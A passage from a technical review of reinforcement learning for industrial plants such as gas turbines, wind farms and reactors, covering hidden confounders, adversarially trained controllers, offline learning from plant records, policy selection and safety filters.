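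Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, develop methods for cases where neither is possible. An *instrumental variable* is something that changes the action but affects the result only through that action, such as which crew is on duty. Suppose a second crew opens the valve more readily, 95 percent of the time on poor fuel and 45 percent on good. It has the valve open 70 percent of the time instead of 50, and its emissions average 38 instead of 40. Dividing the change in emissions (−2) by the change in the share of time the valve is open (0.2) gives the true effect of opening it, −10, without any fuel data. But the calculation assumes that both crews receive the same mix of fuels and differ in nothing else that affects emissions. If the second crew works at night, when the air is cooler, the answer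 is wrong, and the records may not show it.

### Past measurements and memory

In the valve example, the latest emission reading and the valve position at that time indicate the fuel quality. If the valve was closed a minute ago and emissions were 60, the fuel was poor, and it probably still is. A learner that receives both values can therefore compare the effects of different valve positions on similar fuel, even though nobody recorded the fuel quality.

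This is the usual remedy for drivers and hidden states that the plant does not measure. Depeweg and colleagues replace the missing state s(t) with a window of recent observations:

s(t) ≈ [o(t−n), …, o(t)]

For the gas turbine, they used the current values and the five before them. This window of past values has to reach back at least as far as the plant's delays, which is easy to get wrong. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Julian Quick and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark gave their controller 100 seconds of history. Their two turbines stand seven rotor diameters (560 metres) apart, so air moving at 6 to 7 m/s takes 80 to 93 seconds to travel between them. Wakes travel more slowly than the wind around them, so the window may be slightly too short to include the effect of the oldest yaw movement in it.

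Longer windows make learning harder. Thirty sensors over 100 steps make 3,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant, and a learner with limited data will mistake coincidences among them for real patterns. A *recurrent network* avoids such long inputs by carrying a compact memory from step to step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite work by Hausknecht and Stone from 2015, in which a recurrent version of the Atari program played equally well when it received only one frame at a time. The network still has to learn what to remember, and it can do that only from examples in which the memory affected the outcome.

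Neither method helps much with ageing or the seasons, because a few minutes of history contain almost no information about them. Operating hours, time since the last compressor wash or a monthly average would be more useful inputs. Some influences also have similar effects on the data. A fouled compressor and a hot day both reduce the air flow through a gas turbine, and air-flow history cannot distinguish them without a temperature reading.

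Poor measurements need a different treatment, because a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in its inputs will also react to noise. In the wind tunnel study, the ordinary learning method made the yaw commands chatter. The researchers added a training penalty of the form

λ · ‖π(s) − π(s̃)‖²

where π(s) is the policy's action and s̃ is the same observation with a little random noise added. The penalty is small if the policy chooses nearly the same yaw for both. The price is slower switching where the best action really does change sharply, such as the few degrees around a wind blowing straight down the row.

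### Training over varied conditions

If engineers have a simulator, they can vary the drivers during training. In *domain randomization* they draw new conditions for each run and train the policy for the best average result. A *robust* formulation instead prepares for the worst member of a set P of possible plants:

maximise over policies: min over p in P of E[return on plant p]

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues varied a property such as leg length between runs in two ways. In one, they drew its value at random for each run. In the other, the value rose gradually from run to run and then jumped back, like the wear on equipment that is eventually replaced. Wider variation slowed learning in both cases.

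Training for the best average result, like a limit on average cost, gives little weight to rare conditions, such as poor fuel in 1 percent of the runs. The robust formulation avoids this weakness but tends to produce overly cautious policies. For example, a combustor policy trained for the worst possible fuel would keep its pilot flame rich every day and emit more NOx than necessary on good fuel. Researchers have proposed compromises that soften the worst case, but someone still has to choose the set P, and a plant can encounter conditions outside P.

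Varied training works better if the policy can also detect the current conditions. A policy given a few minutes of history can infer which fuel is being burned and adjust the fuel split, whereas one without memory has to use a single split that suits all fuels moderately well.

### Separating plant noise from lack of data

A learned model's prediction can be uncertain because the plant itself varies, for instance with gusts or fuel quality, or because the model has seen too little data. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate the two separately.

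Their model predicts

y = f(x, z; W) + ε

where x holds the observations and actions, W is the network's weights, z is a random hidden input and ε is ordinary measurement noise. The hidden input stands for whatever the plant does not measure. The network is *Bayesian*, meaning that it keeps a whole range of weights that fit the data instead of a single best set. The total variance then splits into two parts:

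Var(y) = Var_W( E[y | W] ) + E_W( Var[y | W] )

The first part measures how much the plausible models' predictions differ, and the second measures how much y varies within each model. Suppose two equally plausible models predict average emissions of 40 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 3. The difference between the models contributes a variance of 25 and the plant noise contributes 9. Since most of the variance comes from the difference between the models, collecting more data is worthwhile.

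Depeweg and colleagues add a penalty to the cost at each step, with separate weights a and b:

√( a² · model variance + b² · noise variance )

On the Industrial Benchmark, Depeweg and colleagues learned from the records of a controller that varied its actions only a little. A policy trained without any penalty performed well in the model, but after about 20 steps its real costs drifted away from the predicted ones. The best compromise penalised only the model variance, and a penalty on noise made the results worse. On a wind turbine simulator, the best policies had a heavy penalty on noise, which kept the turbine away from states where turbulence raised costs. The best penalty weights therefore depend on the plant. Depeweg and colleagues found them by running the policies on the simulators, which an engineer who has only records cannot do.

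Their 2016 work used 40,000 observations of real turbine data from 30 sensors. The researchers trained an ordinary neural network on these records to serve as a substitute turbine. They then generated new data from it and withheld most of its inputs from the models being compared, to imitate influences that nobody measures. Of these models, an ordinary network had the smallest average prediction error, 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the best model with a hidden input. But the policy trained with the hidden-input model scored −0.41, better than the −0.65 scored by the policy trained with the ordinary network. The hidden-input model, which represents the spread of possible outcomes, was more useful for control despite predicting the average slightly less well. This advantage is somewhat uncertain, because it comes from five runs and the ordinary network's scores varied widely. The researchers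 also tested every policy only in the substitute turbine, so any confounding in the original records would have affected the test as well.

The hidden input does not solve the valve problem. The model draws z from the same distribution whatever the action, but the operators' valve positions depended on the fuel. The model would learn that emissions are usually 50 and sometimes 20 with the valve open, and usually 30 and sometimes 60 with it closed. It would correctly estimate a large plant noise, with a standard deviation of 9 in both positions. The closed valve would still come out as the better choice, and more records would shrink the model variance without correcting this error. The model also draws a new z at every step, so it treats a fuel that lasts all day as noise that changes from minute to minute.

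Another weakness of these models is that different combinations of weights and hidden inputs can explain the same data equally well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the most probable combination is biased, and that more data can shift the model towards explanations that work poorly on new cases.

### Sensor faults and attacks

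A faulty sensor gives the controller wrong readings of an outside influence such as wind speed, often without warning. Engineers usually simulate such faults in training by adding random noise and a constant offset to the measurements. Quick and colleagues suspected that this noise misses the most dangerous errors, in which several sensors are wrong together at a bad moment. An attacker with access to a wind farm's data links could cause such errors deliberately.

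They therefore trained a second learner, an *adversary*, to falsify the measurements. The adversary sees the true state of a simulated farm of two turbines, while the controller sees only the falsified readings. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, so it gains whatever the controller loses. Its errors have to stay within these limits:

| Measurement | Largest error |
|---|---|
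| Wind speed | ±4 m/s |
| Wind direction | ±10° |
| Yaw angle | ±20° |
| Power | ±0.5 MW |

Each error starts at zero and can change by at most a tenth of its limit every 10 seconds. A direction error also shifts the yaw readings, which can then be wrong by up to 30 degrees.

Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training the controller and its adversary. In the *Arms Race*, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, and the next adversary trains against that controller. In *Synthetic Self Play*, each new controller trains against a random choice from all earlier adversaries and ordinary noise. In *Self-Play*, the controller and the adversary learn at the same time.

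The researchers then tested the best controllers against the strongest adversaries. In the worst case, a controller trained only with ordinary noise produced 39 percent less power than turbines that face the wind, while the best Arms Race controller produced 7.9 percent more. In one attack, the adversary made the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero, and the noise-trained controller responded with yaw angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real machine. Against the same adversary, the Arms Race controller produced about 16 percent more power than turbines facing the wind.

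The 7.9 percent is the worst result against a handful of selected adversaries in five wind cases, not a guaranteed minimum. A new adversary trained against the finished controller might push the figure lower, since adversaries in the Arms Race usually beat the controllers they had trained against. Quick and colleagues warn that repeating the training with different random numbers would almost certainly give different results.

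Some of the hardened controllers could no longer run the farm well in normal conditions. The sixth Arms Race controller could no longer cope with ordinary noise, and the ninth performed badly with perfect sensors. Synthetic Self Play kept normal performance higher for most of the training, presumably because training still included old opponents and ordinary noise, but it too lost the ability to run with perfect sensors after the eighth round. An engineer who hardens a controller against attacks therefore has to repeat all the ordinary tests afterwards. A wind farm spends nearly all its time in normal conditions, so a small drop in performance there could easily lose more energy than a rare attack.

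Quick and colleagues also tested a controller that calculates yaw angles from a wake model called PyWake. With perfect sensors it did very well. Several adversaries cancelled its gain, but its power fell only to about that of turbines facing the wind. The test design ensured this, because false readings could affect only the calculated offset, which the turbines still applied to the true wind direction. Quick and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that real turbines usually have limits against extreme misalignment. The learned controllers had no such protection, which partly explains their 39 percent loss. A hard limit on yaw, based on a separate sensor that the adversary could not reach, might have prevented the most extreme movements without adversarial training.

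The tests used only wind speeds of 6 to 7 m/s and directions within 3 degrees of the turbine row, without turbulence. At these wind speeds, an error of half a megawatt was enough to hide the rear turbine's entire output. In strong wind, the same turbine produces up to 2 megawatts, so a dead power sensor would cause an error up to four times as large as any in the controller's training. The error would also appear at once instead of building up over 100 seconds.

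## Learning from plant records instead of live experiments

Quick and colleagues could let an adversary attack their wind farm because it was simulated. On a running plant, even careful exploration is hard to justify, since a plant as simple as BurnSim would need months of it. But many plants have years of stored measurements and control actions. *Offline reinforcement learning*, also called batch reinforcement learning, learns a policy from such records alone.

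Turbines often record sensor data several times a second, and much of it goes unused. Chemical plants have another reason to use their records. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) point out in *HOFLON* that start-ups and changes of product grade still depend on a few experienced operators, many of whom are retiring, and that plants often lack a model good enough to automate these steps.

Plant records usually cover only a narrow range of actions. The controller or operators behind them are called the *behaviour policy*, and a good one avoids risky actions. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 100 simulated reactor start-ups. The permitted coolant temperature ranged from 280 to 400 K, but it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K in all 100 start-ups, so the records contain no data on more than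 95 percent of the permitted range. Plant records can also contain fewer separate runs than their size suggests. *NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for offline learning, gives the example of a power grid whose controller acts every five minutes. A year of its data amounts to only about 52 week-long runs.

If a controller always makes the same move in the same situation, the plant's records contain no other move to compare it with. Even when the records contain different moves, comparing them can mislead if operators chose between them based on something unrecorded, such as fuel quality.

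### How the maximum picks out overestimates

Q-learning updates its value estimates with the Bellman equation, which adds the reward to the discounted value of the best next action. The plant records contain the reward and the next state, but not most of the actions that Q-learning compares to find the best one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls having to estimate the value of such unseen actions the central danger of offline learning.

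Suppose operators always use the same fuel split in a certain situation, and that split has a true value of 60. Ten other splits each have a true value of 50, but nobody has tried them. The learning algorithm estimates their values by extrapolation, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 65. In about four cases out of five, the algorithm will select an untried split because its estimated value is above 60, although its true value is 50. With 100 untried splits, the highest estimate averages about 75.

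The update then carries the error back to earlier states. If the maximum adds 5 to the value of every state and γ is 0.95, the error in Q grows to 0.95 · 5 / 0.05 = 95, or 19 times the original error.

A learner that can experiment corrects an overestimate by trying the action and seeing the result, which an offline learner cannot do. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020), in *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DDPG, a method that assumes continued experiments, on Industrial Benchmark records from a mediocre controller that never took random actions. DDPG scored about −960 (closer to zero is better), while methods designed for offline learning scored between −114 and −83 on the same records.

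### How a policy finds the errors in a plant model

The alternative is to learn a model that predicts the plant's next state and train the policy on its predictions. This removes the maximum over Q but doesn't solve the underlying problem.

Suppose a combustor's records cover pilot fuel shares from 18 to 22 percent. In that range, each one-point cut in the share lowers NOx slightly and hardly changes the humming. A model fitted to these records may extend both trends and predict very low NOx and quiet combustion at 10 percent. Training the policy to maximize predicted reward then lowers the share to 10 percent, where the real flame may oscillate violently. More training on the same model will not correct the error, because every simulated run repeats it.

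Errors also build up over time, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. *Learning Control Policies for Variable Objectives from Offline Data* used a learned model to train policies to balance a pole on a cart, and the results got worse when the simulated runs were longer than about 80 steps. The model was trained on records of random actions, which cover the range of conditions far better than plant records do. It predicted the return well for most objectives, but for one it predicted a return of −34 where the true simulator gave −44.

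### Keeping the policy near the records

The simplest remedy is to penalise any departure from the recorded actions. A 2021 method called TD3+BC trains the policy π to

maximise λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the action that the records contain for state s. With λ at zero, the policy just copies the records, which is called *behaviour cloning*. A larger λ gives the value estimates more influence.

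Other methods compare probabilities instead of single actions. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, derive one formula that connects several of them:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α) · β(a|s)^(λ/α)

Here β(a|s) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and α sets how strongly the new policy favours high values. If operators chose a familiar action 99 percent of the time and a rare one 1 percent of the time, and the learner estimates their values as 1 and 3, the formula with α = 1 and λ = 0 gives the rare action a probability of 88 percent. This falls to 7 percent at λ = 1 and to less than 0.1 percent at λ = 2. The larger λ prevents a mistake if the 3 is an overestimate, but gives up most of the possible gain if it is correct.

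A second remedy is to penalise uncertainty. A method called MOPO trains several plant models, each of which predicts a spread σ as well as an average, and reduces the predicted reward by the largest spread:

r_used = r_predicted − λ · σ_max

A related method, MOReL, ends a simulated run early when its models disagree by more than a threshold. Both methods depend on the models being uncertain where their predictions are inaccurate.

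Pessimistic values are the third remedy. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the error that training minimises:

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions)

This lowers the value of actions that the policy would take and raises the value of recorded ones, so an untried action has to look much better than a familiar one before the policy adopts it. *Implicit Q-learning* goes further and never evaluates unrecorded actions. It estimates the value of a state from recorded actions only, and a typical setting penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. The resulting estimate is close to the value of the best recorded action for that state.

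Each of these remedies has a strength setting. If it is too low, the overestimates return, and if it is too high, the policy never improves on the operators. Engineers would normally tune such a setting by trying several values on the plant, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

### Siemens' methods from 2020 to 2023

Swazinna and colleagues developed their 2020 method, MOOSE, with turbine control in mind. It trains several neural models of the plant, runs the policy inside them and minimises

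L = −λ · R + (1 − λ) · P

R is the predicted return, a weighted mix of the models' average prediction and their lowest one. P measures how unfamiliar the policy's states and actions are. MOOSE calculates P with an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on the records, the autoencoder reconstructs familiar combinations of state and action well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the penalty. The policy may differ from the behaviour policy as long as it stays among combinations that the records contain.

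Swazinna and colleagues tested their method, MOOSE, on 16 datasets of 100,000 steps each from the Industrial Benchmark. The records came from an optimized, a mediocre or a deliberately bad controller, with between 0 and 100 percent random actions mixed in. Without live trials, an engineer can't tell which round of training produced the best policy. The researchers therefore took the policies from the last tenth of training in ten runs and reported the tenth percentile of their performance instead of the average, which is roughly what an unlucky engineer would get. MOOSE beat three leading methods that use no plant model on 14 of the 16 datasets.

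In 2022, *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* extended the test to nine methods. One of them, WSBC, is another Siemens method that limits how far the policy network's weights may move from those of a network that copies the records. Four of the datasets show the range of results.

| Method | Bad controller, 20% random | Mediocre, 0% random | Mediocre, 60% random | Optimized, 0% random |
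|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | −327 | −89 | −80 | −61 |
| TD3+BC | −289 | −80 | −74 | −60 |
| MOPO | −110 | −102 | −86 | −126 |
| MOReL | −327 | −122 | −327 | −284 |
| MOOSE | −128 | −83 | −71 | −60 |
| WSBC | −118 | −71 | −243 | −60 |

WSBC had the best score on 11 of the 16 datasets and MOOSE on two. Both train the policy directly in the plant model. MOPO and MOReL use the model to produce extra data for a value-based learner, and they did much worse on most of the datasets. MOReL's check for unfamiliar states failed to stop simulated runs that went on for hundreds of steps, far beyond the point where the model was accurate. On nearly all the datasets with random actions, its policies drove the steerings to the edge of their range, mostly where there were no data. The researchers suspect that the models failed to distinguish the benchmark's complicated noise from their own lack of data.

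Even the best method, WSBC, was not dependable. Using the mediocre controller's records, it scored −69 with 40 percent random actions and −63 with 80 percent, but −243 with 60 percent, far below the original controller's score of about −75. An engineer who chose WSBC for its good results elsewhere would have had no warning of this failure before running the policy.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, responded by leaving the strength setting to the operator. Their method, LION, trains a single policy that receives λ as an extra input. During training, the program draws λ at random between 0 and 1, mostly near the two ends, and maximises the sum over a simulated run of

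γ^t · [ λ · r − (1 − λ) · (a − b)² ]

where r is the lowest reward that any of the plant models predicts, a is the policy's action and b is the action that a learned copy of the behaviour policy would take. At λ = 0 the policy imitates the old controller, and at λ = 1 it ignores the old controller and pursues predicted reward alone. An extra term ties the policy to the actual recorded actions at λ = 0. Without it, the copy drifted into states that the records did not contain.

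The operator starts at λ = 0, checks that the plant behaves as usual and raises λ in small steps. If performance drops, the operator returns to the last good setting at once, without retraining. On 13 of the 16 datasets, some value of λ matched or beat the best earlier method, and on the other three LION came close. This comparison favours LION a little, because Swazinna and colleagues tried many values of λ on the true benchmark but ran the other methods with their standard settings. A more realistic test used the stepwise procedure on three datasets. On the mediocre controller's records without random actions, the procedure stopped at λ = 0.2 with a score of −70.8, against −87.8 for MOPO policies tried in the same way. MOPO did worse because its policies came from separate training runs, and neighbouring settings often behaved very differently.

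LION's procedure is still an experiment on the plant, though a gradual one. It works when performance declines smoothly beyond the best λ, as it did on the Industrial Benchmark, where no setting breaks anything. In BurnSim the reward stays above 3 after escape has become impossible, so an operator waiting for a drop would act too late. Swazinna and colleagues also note that the first step might fail if, for instance, several operators ran the plant in different ways, because a single copy of their behaviour may not represent any of them well.

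A 2023 follow-up from Siemens let operators change the weights in the reward after training, for example to favour power when demand is high and component life at other times. More recent research has tended to automate the choice of λ, which LION gave to the operator. The method of Han and colleagues adjusts λ during training until the policy's actions are, on average, likely enough under the behaviour policy, but it still needs a threshold for "likely enough".

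### Choosing a policy before it touches the plant

In practice a team will train many policies, with different methods and settings, but may run only one or two. It needs to know beforehand which is best and whether any beats the present controller. Swazinna and colleagues give a reason to expect this to be hard. If a method of judging policies from records were more accurate than the one used in training, engineers should train with that method instead.

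One approach, *fitted Q evaluation*, holds the policy fixed, estimates its Q from the records and averages that over the starting states. It has to value the policy's own actions, so it extrapolates in the same places as training did. *Importance sampling* instead gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a run is the product over all its steps of

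π(a|s) / β(a|s)

If this ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the run gets a weight of almost 14,000, compared with about 0.00003 if the ratio is 0.9. The estimate then depends mostly on the few runs with large weights. If the old controller never varied its actions, there may be no recorded run that matches the new policy.

The first version of *NeoRL* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2021) tested fitted Q evaluation on hundreds of policies for a simulated walking robot. The true results were scaled so that the worst policy scored 0 and the best scored 1. The policy that the evaluation ranked first scored 0.091 on average, compared with 0.430 for a policy picked at random. Even the best of the five top-ranked policies averaged 0.334, so choosing a policy by this evaluation was worse than picking one at random for this robot.

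The 2022 version covers 52 tasks, including the Industrial Benchmark, stock trading and energy storage in buildings. Qin and colleagues ranked ten policies or methods on each task, with 1 as the best rank. They first picked each learning method's best policy by running the candidates in the true simulator, which no plant operator can do, and then picked it again from records.

| How the researchers picked the policy | Existing controller | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
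|---|---|---|---|
| Running it in the true simulator | 4.88 | 5.04 | 2.19 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.35 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 3.69 | 3.77 | 4.60 |

CQL could produce better policies than the existing controller, but the evaluation methods could not identify them. A team with only records would, on average, have done best by keeping its existing controller. Increasing the number of recorded runs of the same kind from 1,000 to 10,000 improved the results of only three of the seven learning methods.

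Results from one set of records also transfer poorly to another. The BCQ method did about as well as MOOSE on the optimized controller's records in the Siemens comparison, but it scored worse than random actions on all nine Industrial Benchmark datasets in the 2021 *NeoRL* tests. A simple method that trained inside a learned plant model and penalized departures from the behaviour policy beat the existing controller on six of the nine, but only when the researchers could select policies in the true simulator.

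### Delays, outside disturbances and safety limits

In *NeoRL-2*, Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) added difficulties they had met in several years of applying offline learning. Their seven simulated tasks include actions with delayed effects, outside influences the controller can't change, and safety limits that are hard to check when the controller chooses an action. The records are even more conservative, like those of control systems already in service. Current methods often struggled to beat the policy that collected the data.

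Progress since then is hard to relate to plants. Han and colleagues report the best overall results among the methods they compared on *NeoRL-2* and an older set of tests, but outperforming other learning methods does not yet show that a method outperforms the controller already in service. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) follows earlier studies in using only the three robot tasks from the original *NeoRL*, leaving out the Industrial Benchmark. A new method can therefore score well on *NeoRL* without being tested on the long delays and hidden fatigue variables that make the Industrial Benchmark difficult.

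The evidence on safety limits comes from simulated vehicles and robots. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) compares methods by their reward and their penalty for safety violations. On one task with a car, an earlier method earned the highest reward, 0.22, with a penalty of 40. The new method reduced the penalty to 0.72, but its reward was about zero, so the car was fairly safe but did not accomplish its task. On another task, the new method earned 0.61 with a penalty of 0.80, while behaviour cloning earned 0.35 with a penalty of 1.54. A safety limit thus need not reduce performance, but sometimes a policy learned from records can meet it only by giving up the task.

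### Reactor start-ups from records

Durkin and colleagues designed HOFLON for operations with a clear beginning and end, such as starting a reactor. Because each recorded run is complete, they can label every step with the return that actually followed it and fit Q to those labels. Training doesn't take a maximum over untried actions, so overestimates do not compound. The fitted Q estimates only the return to expect after one chosen action if the plant then continues under its old control.

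HOFLON has no policy network. At every step, a numerical solver searches for the action a that maximises

Q(s, a) − λ₁ · φ(s, a) − λ₂ · ‖a − a_previous‖²

where φ is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, as in MOOSE, and the last term discourages abrupt moves. The maximum returns here, at the moment of decision, and φ is supposed to keep it honest.

Durkin and colleagues tested HOFLON in simulation on the start-up of a polymer reactor, which can overheat, and on a change of paper grade. On both plants, it earned a higher reward than implicit Q-learning and, on average, a higher reward than the best run in the records. They conclude that it could automate such operations better than current experts perform them. But the reactor records came from two simple PI loops (PID without the derivative term) with randomly weakened settings, and the paper-machine records also came from PI control.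 Beating the best of those runs is an improvement, but no human expert took part in the tests. They also did not compare HOFLON with model predictive control, which they say has made grade changes in polyethylene plants 25 to 50 percent faster.

In November 2026, Chan and colleagues tested what the autoencoder contributes by running 15 reactor start-ups, which combined five trained versions of Q with three sequences of measurement noise. Without the autoencoder penalty, four of the 15 failed. But in one typical state the penalty varied by only 0.024 across the possible actions, while Q varied by 247. The penalty could therefore change the outcome only when several actions had almost the same predicted return, and then it shifted the choice towards a familiar one. This protection is weak, because a large overestimate in Q would easily outweigh the penalty.

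They replaced both components with a Gaussian process, which predicts a return μ together with its own uncertainty σ. This uncertainty is generally larger away from the data. The solver now maximises

μ − κ · σ − λ₂ · ‖a − a_previous‖²

Of 15 start-ups, 13 failed with κ = 0, which ignores uncertainty, and none failed with κ = 3. The median return was 13,464 and the lowest was 13,398. The original HOFLON had a median of 13,393 and a lowest return of 12,411, and the average return in the records was 10,414.

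At κ = 0, the controller failed in 13 of 15 start-ups, even though its model had passed the usual test. On five recorded runs kept out of training, the model explained 97.8 percent of the variation in returns, and its 95 percent intervals contained 94 percent of the actual values. This accuracy on old records did not predict the failures because the solver chose actions that those records did not contain.

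The result for κ = 3 has limits too. If the model is right, the true expected return exceeds μ − 3σ with a probability of 99.87 percent for any one action, but the solver compares several hundred actions and picks the one that looks best. Zero failures in 15 independent runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 18 percent, and these runs were not fully independent because they shared trained models and noise sequences. They also all used the same reactor parameters, so they did not test the effects of fouling or a change of raw material. A second version of the Gaussian process, which made a different assumption about how smoothly returns vary, needed κ of at least 3 to stay near the data, and that much caution held the reactor 2 K away from its target temperature.

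### Training in a simulator first

A simulator isn't limited to the conditions in the plant's records. The policy can try a bad fuel split thousands of times, and engineers can test it on a load rejection that the real turbine has never experienced. They can also rank policies by running them in the simulator. Where a good, cheap simulator exists, using it is better than learning from records alone, but Qin and colleagues consider building an accurate one unrealistic for many industrial tasks.

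A policy can exploit the errors of a hand-built simulator just as it exploits those of a learned model. A learned model is usually least accurate where records are scarce, which engineers can check. The errors of a physical simulator are largest where its builders simplified something, and this may be in the middle of the normal operating range. The noise-limited wind farm controller and the nuclear plant controller of Sun and colleagues both had problems after they were moved from one simulator to another. A real plant differs further because of worn valves, drifting sensors and delays. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) addresses the case where a controller for a system with delays must be trained on records from a simulator without them. The learner must reconstruct from those records what a delayed controller would have observed.

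Training over varied conditions and fitting the simulator to plant records both narrow the gap between simulator and plant somewhat, but the remaining learning on the plant is still expensive. According to *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control via Expert Demonstrations*, an April 2026 study, a wind farm that learns from scratch can be expected to lose output for years. The study pretrains the policy on an expert controller's actions so that learning does not begin with random yaw movements.

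This kind of pretraining is also behaviour cloning, which has a known weakness. An expert who runs the plant well seldom gets into trouble, so the demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from it. A small error can take the trained policy into states the expert never visited, where it has no demonstrations to copy. Swazinna and colleagues mention a remedy from earlier work, which is to disturb the expert's actions deliberately so that the demonstrations include recoveries. This takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a real turbine it would require deliberately disturbing the machine.

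## Checking and correcting actions while the plant runs

A *safety filter* automatically checks each action a policy proposes before it reaches the plant. The filter predicts whether the action could lead to a forbidden state and, if so, corrects it. It works the same way for a large neural network as for a short formula, however the policy was produced, because it uses only the proposed action and its predicted effect. But the filter needs knowledge of the plant, and most filter failures start with a gap in that knowledge.

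### The nearest acceptable action

Let x be the plant's state, u_policy the proposed action and f a model that predicts the next state. The usual filter solves

minimise over u: (u − u_policy)²

subject to: f(x, u) lies in S, and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

Here S is a safe set, meaning that from every state in it some permitted action keeps the plant in it.

Take again the plant whose state x grows by 10 percent a step unless the controller subtracts a correction u between 0 and 1:

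x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) − u(t)

Even the full correction cannot stop the growth once x exceeds 10, so S is the set of states with x ≤ 10. Suppose x is 9.5 and the policy proposes a correction of 0.2. The next state would be 10.45 − 0.2 = 10.25, which is outside S. The filter therefore raises the correction to 0.45, the smallest value that keeps the next state in S. It would have left a proposed correction of 0.7 unchanged.

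S must be smaller than the set of undamaged states. If damage starts at 12, the plant at x = 11 is still intact but already beyond recovery, like the supercritical turbine in BurnSim. Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) describe such a state as past the "point of no return" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*.

### From clipping to backup controllers

Clipping is the crudest filter. It needs only the actuator's limits and guarantees nothing beyond keeping the action within them. In the example, it would let the correction of 0.2 through.

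Schäfer and colleagues project actions onto a safe set that they compute beforehand. They run model predictive control (MPC) calculations on a mathematical model of the plant to find every combination of state and action from which the plant can still respect its limits. While the plant runs, the filter only has to find the nearest action in the stored set, so the method suits control loops too fast for a full MPC calculation at every step. They tested it on a nonlinear laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, where the policy explored within the limits and training converged.

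The guarantee covers every stored combination, provided the model is right, but storing them all becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. With 20 grid values per variable, a plant with two state variables and one action has 8,000 combinations, while a reactor with ten state variables and three actions has about 80 quadrillion. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) states that computing exact safe sets for nonlinear systems is generally infeasible, and that an inexact set compromises the guarantee.

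A *control barrier function* describes the safe set with a formula instead of a table. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

or, for a plant that moves in steps,

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α) · h(x(t)), with 0 < α ≤ 1

The plant may approach the edge of the set, but more slowly as it gets closer. With h = 10 − x and α = 0.2, x may rise by at most 0.4 when it is 8, and by at most 0.1 when it is 9.5. If the plant starts inside the set and an acceptable action always exists, it stays inside. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) calls this property forward invariance.

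Engineers need a plant model and a valid h for this, and the valid h is harder to get. The distance to damage, 12 − x, is not valid because at x = 12 it would require a correction of 1.2, which is more than the actuator can deliver.

The calculation itself can be very cheap. If the condition on the action is a single linear inequality, b · u ≤ c, then *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) proves that the nearest acceptable action is

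u = u_policy − b · max(0, b · u_policy − c) / ‖b‖²

For the example with S as the safe set, b = −1 and c = −0.45, which again gives 0.45. This formula does not include actuator limits, so it can return an action the valve cannot perform.

*Predictive shielding* avoids mapping the whole safe set. It needs a plant model, a backup controller and a small region where that controller is known to hold the plant safely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) gives the basic procedure:

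1. Simulate one step with the policy's action.
2. Simulate the backup controller from the resulting state.
3. If the backup reaches the small region safely, apply the policy's action. Otherwise apply the backup's action now.

The simulated run must end in the small region, not merely avoid damage. Suppose the backup in the example applies the full correction until x falls to 5, where a correction of 0.5 holds it steady. After the proposed 0.2, x is 10.25, and under the backup it rises slowly, staying below 12 for 21 steps before passing it. A 20-step forecast that checked only for damage would therefore accept the action. Requiring the run to end in the small region prevents this, but it makes a short forecast too strict. From x = 9.45 the backup needs 24 steps to reach 5, so a 20-step forecast would reject an action that brings x to 9.45, even though the plant could recover.

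Hilde Gerold and Sergio Lucia published a version for uncertain plants in March 2026. According to TU Dortmund's *New Publication in Computers & Chemical Engineering*, it becomes more or less conservative depending on the current uncertainty, so the backup makes fewer unnecessary interventions. The backup is a fast approximation of robust MPC, which allows for model errors and disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) makes clear that any strict guarantee for such a plant requires a bound on the disturbances. In the example, a disturbance that can add as much as 0.2 per step shrinks the safe set from x ≤ 10 to x ≤ 8.

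*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* argues that finding a backup controller and its small region is about as hard as finding a large safe set. This concern is valid for a new robot, but less so for a plant that already has a trusted controller in service.

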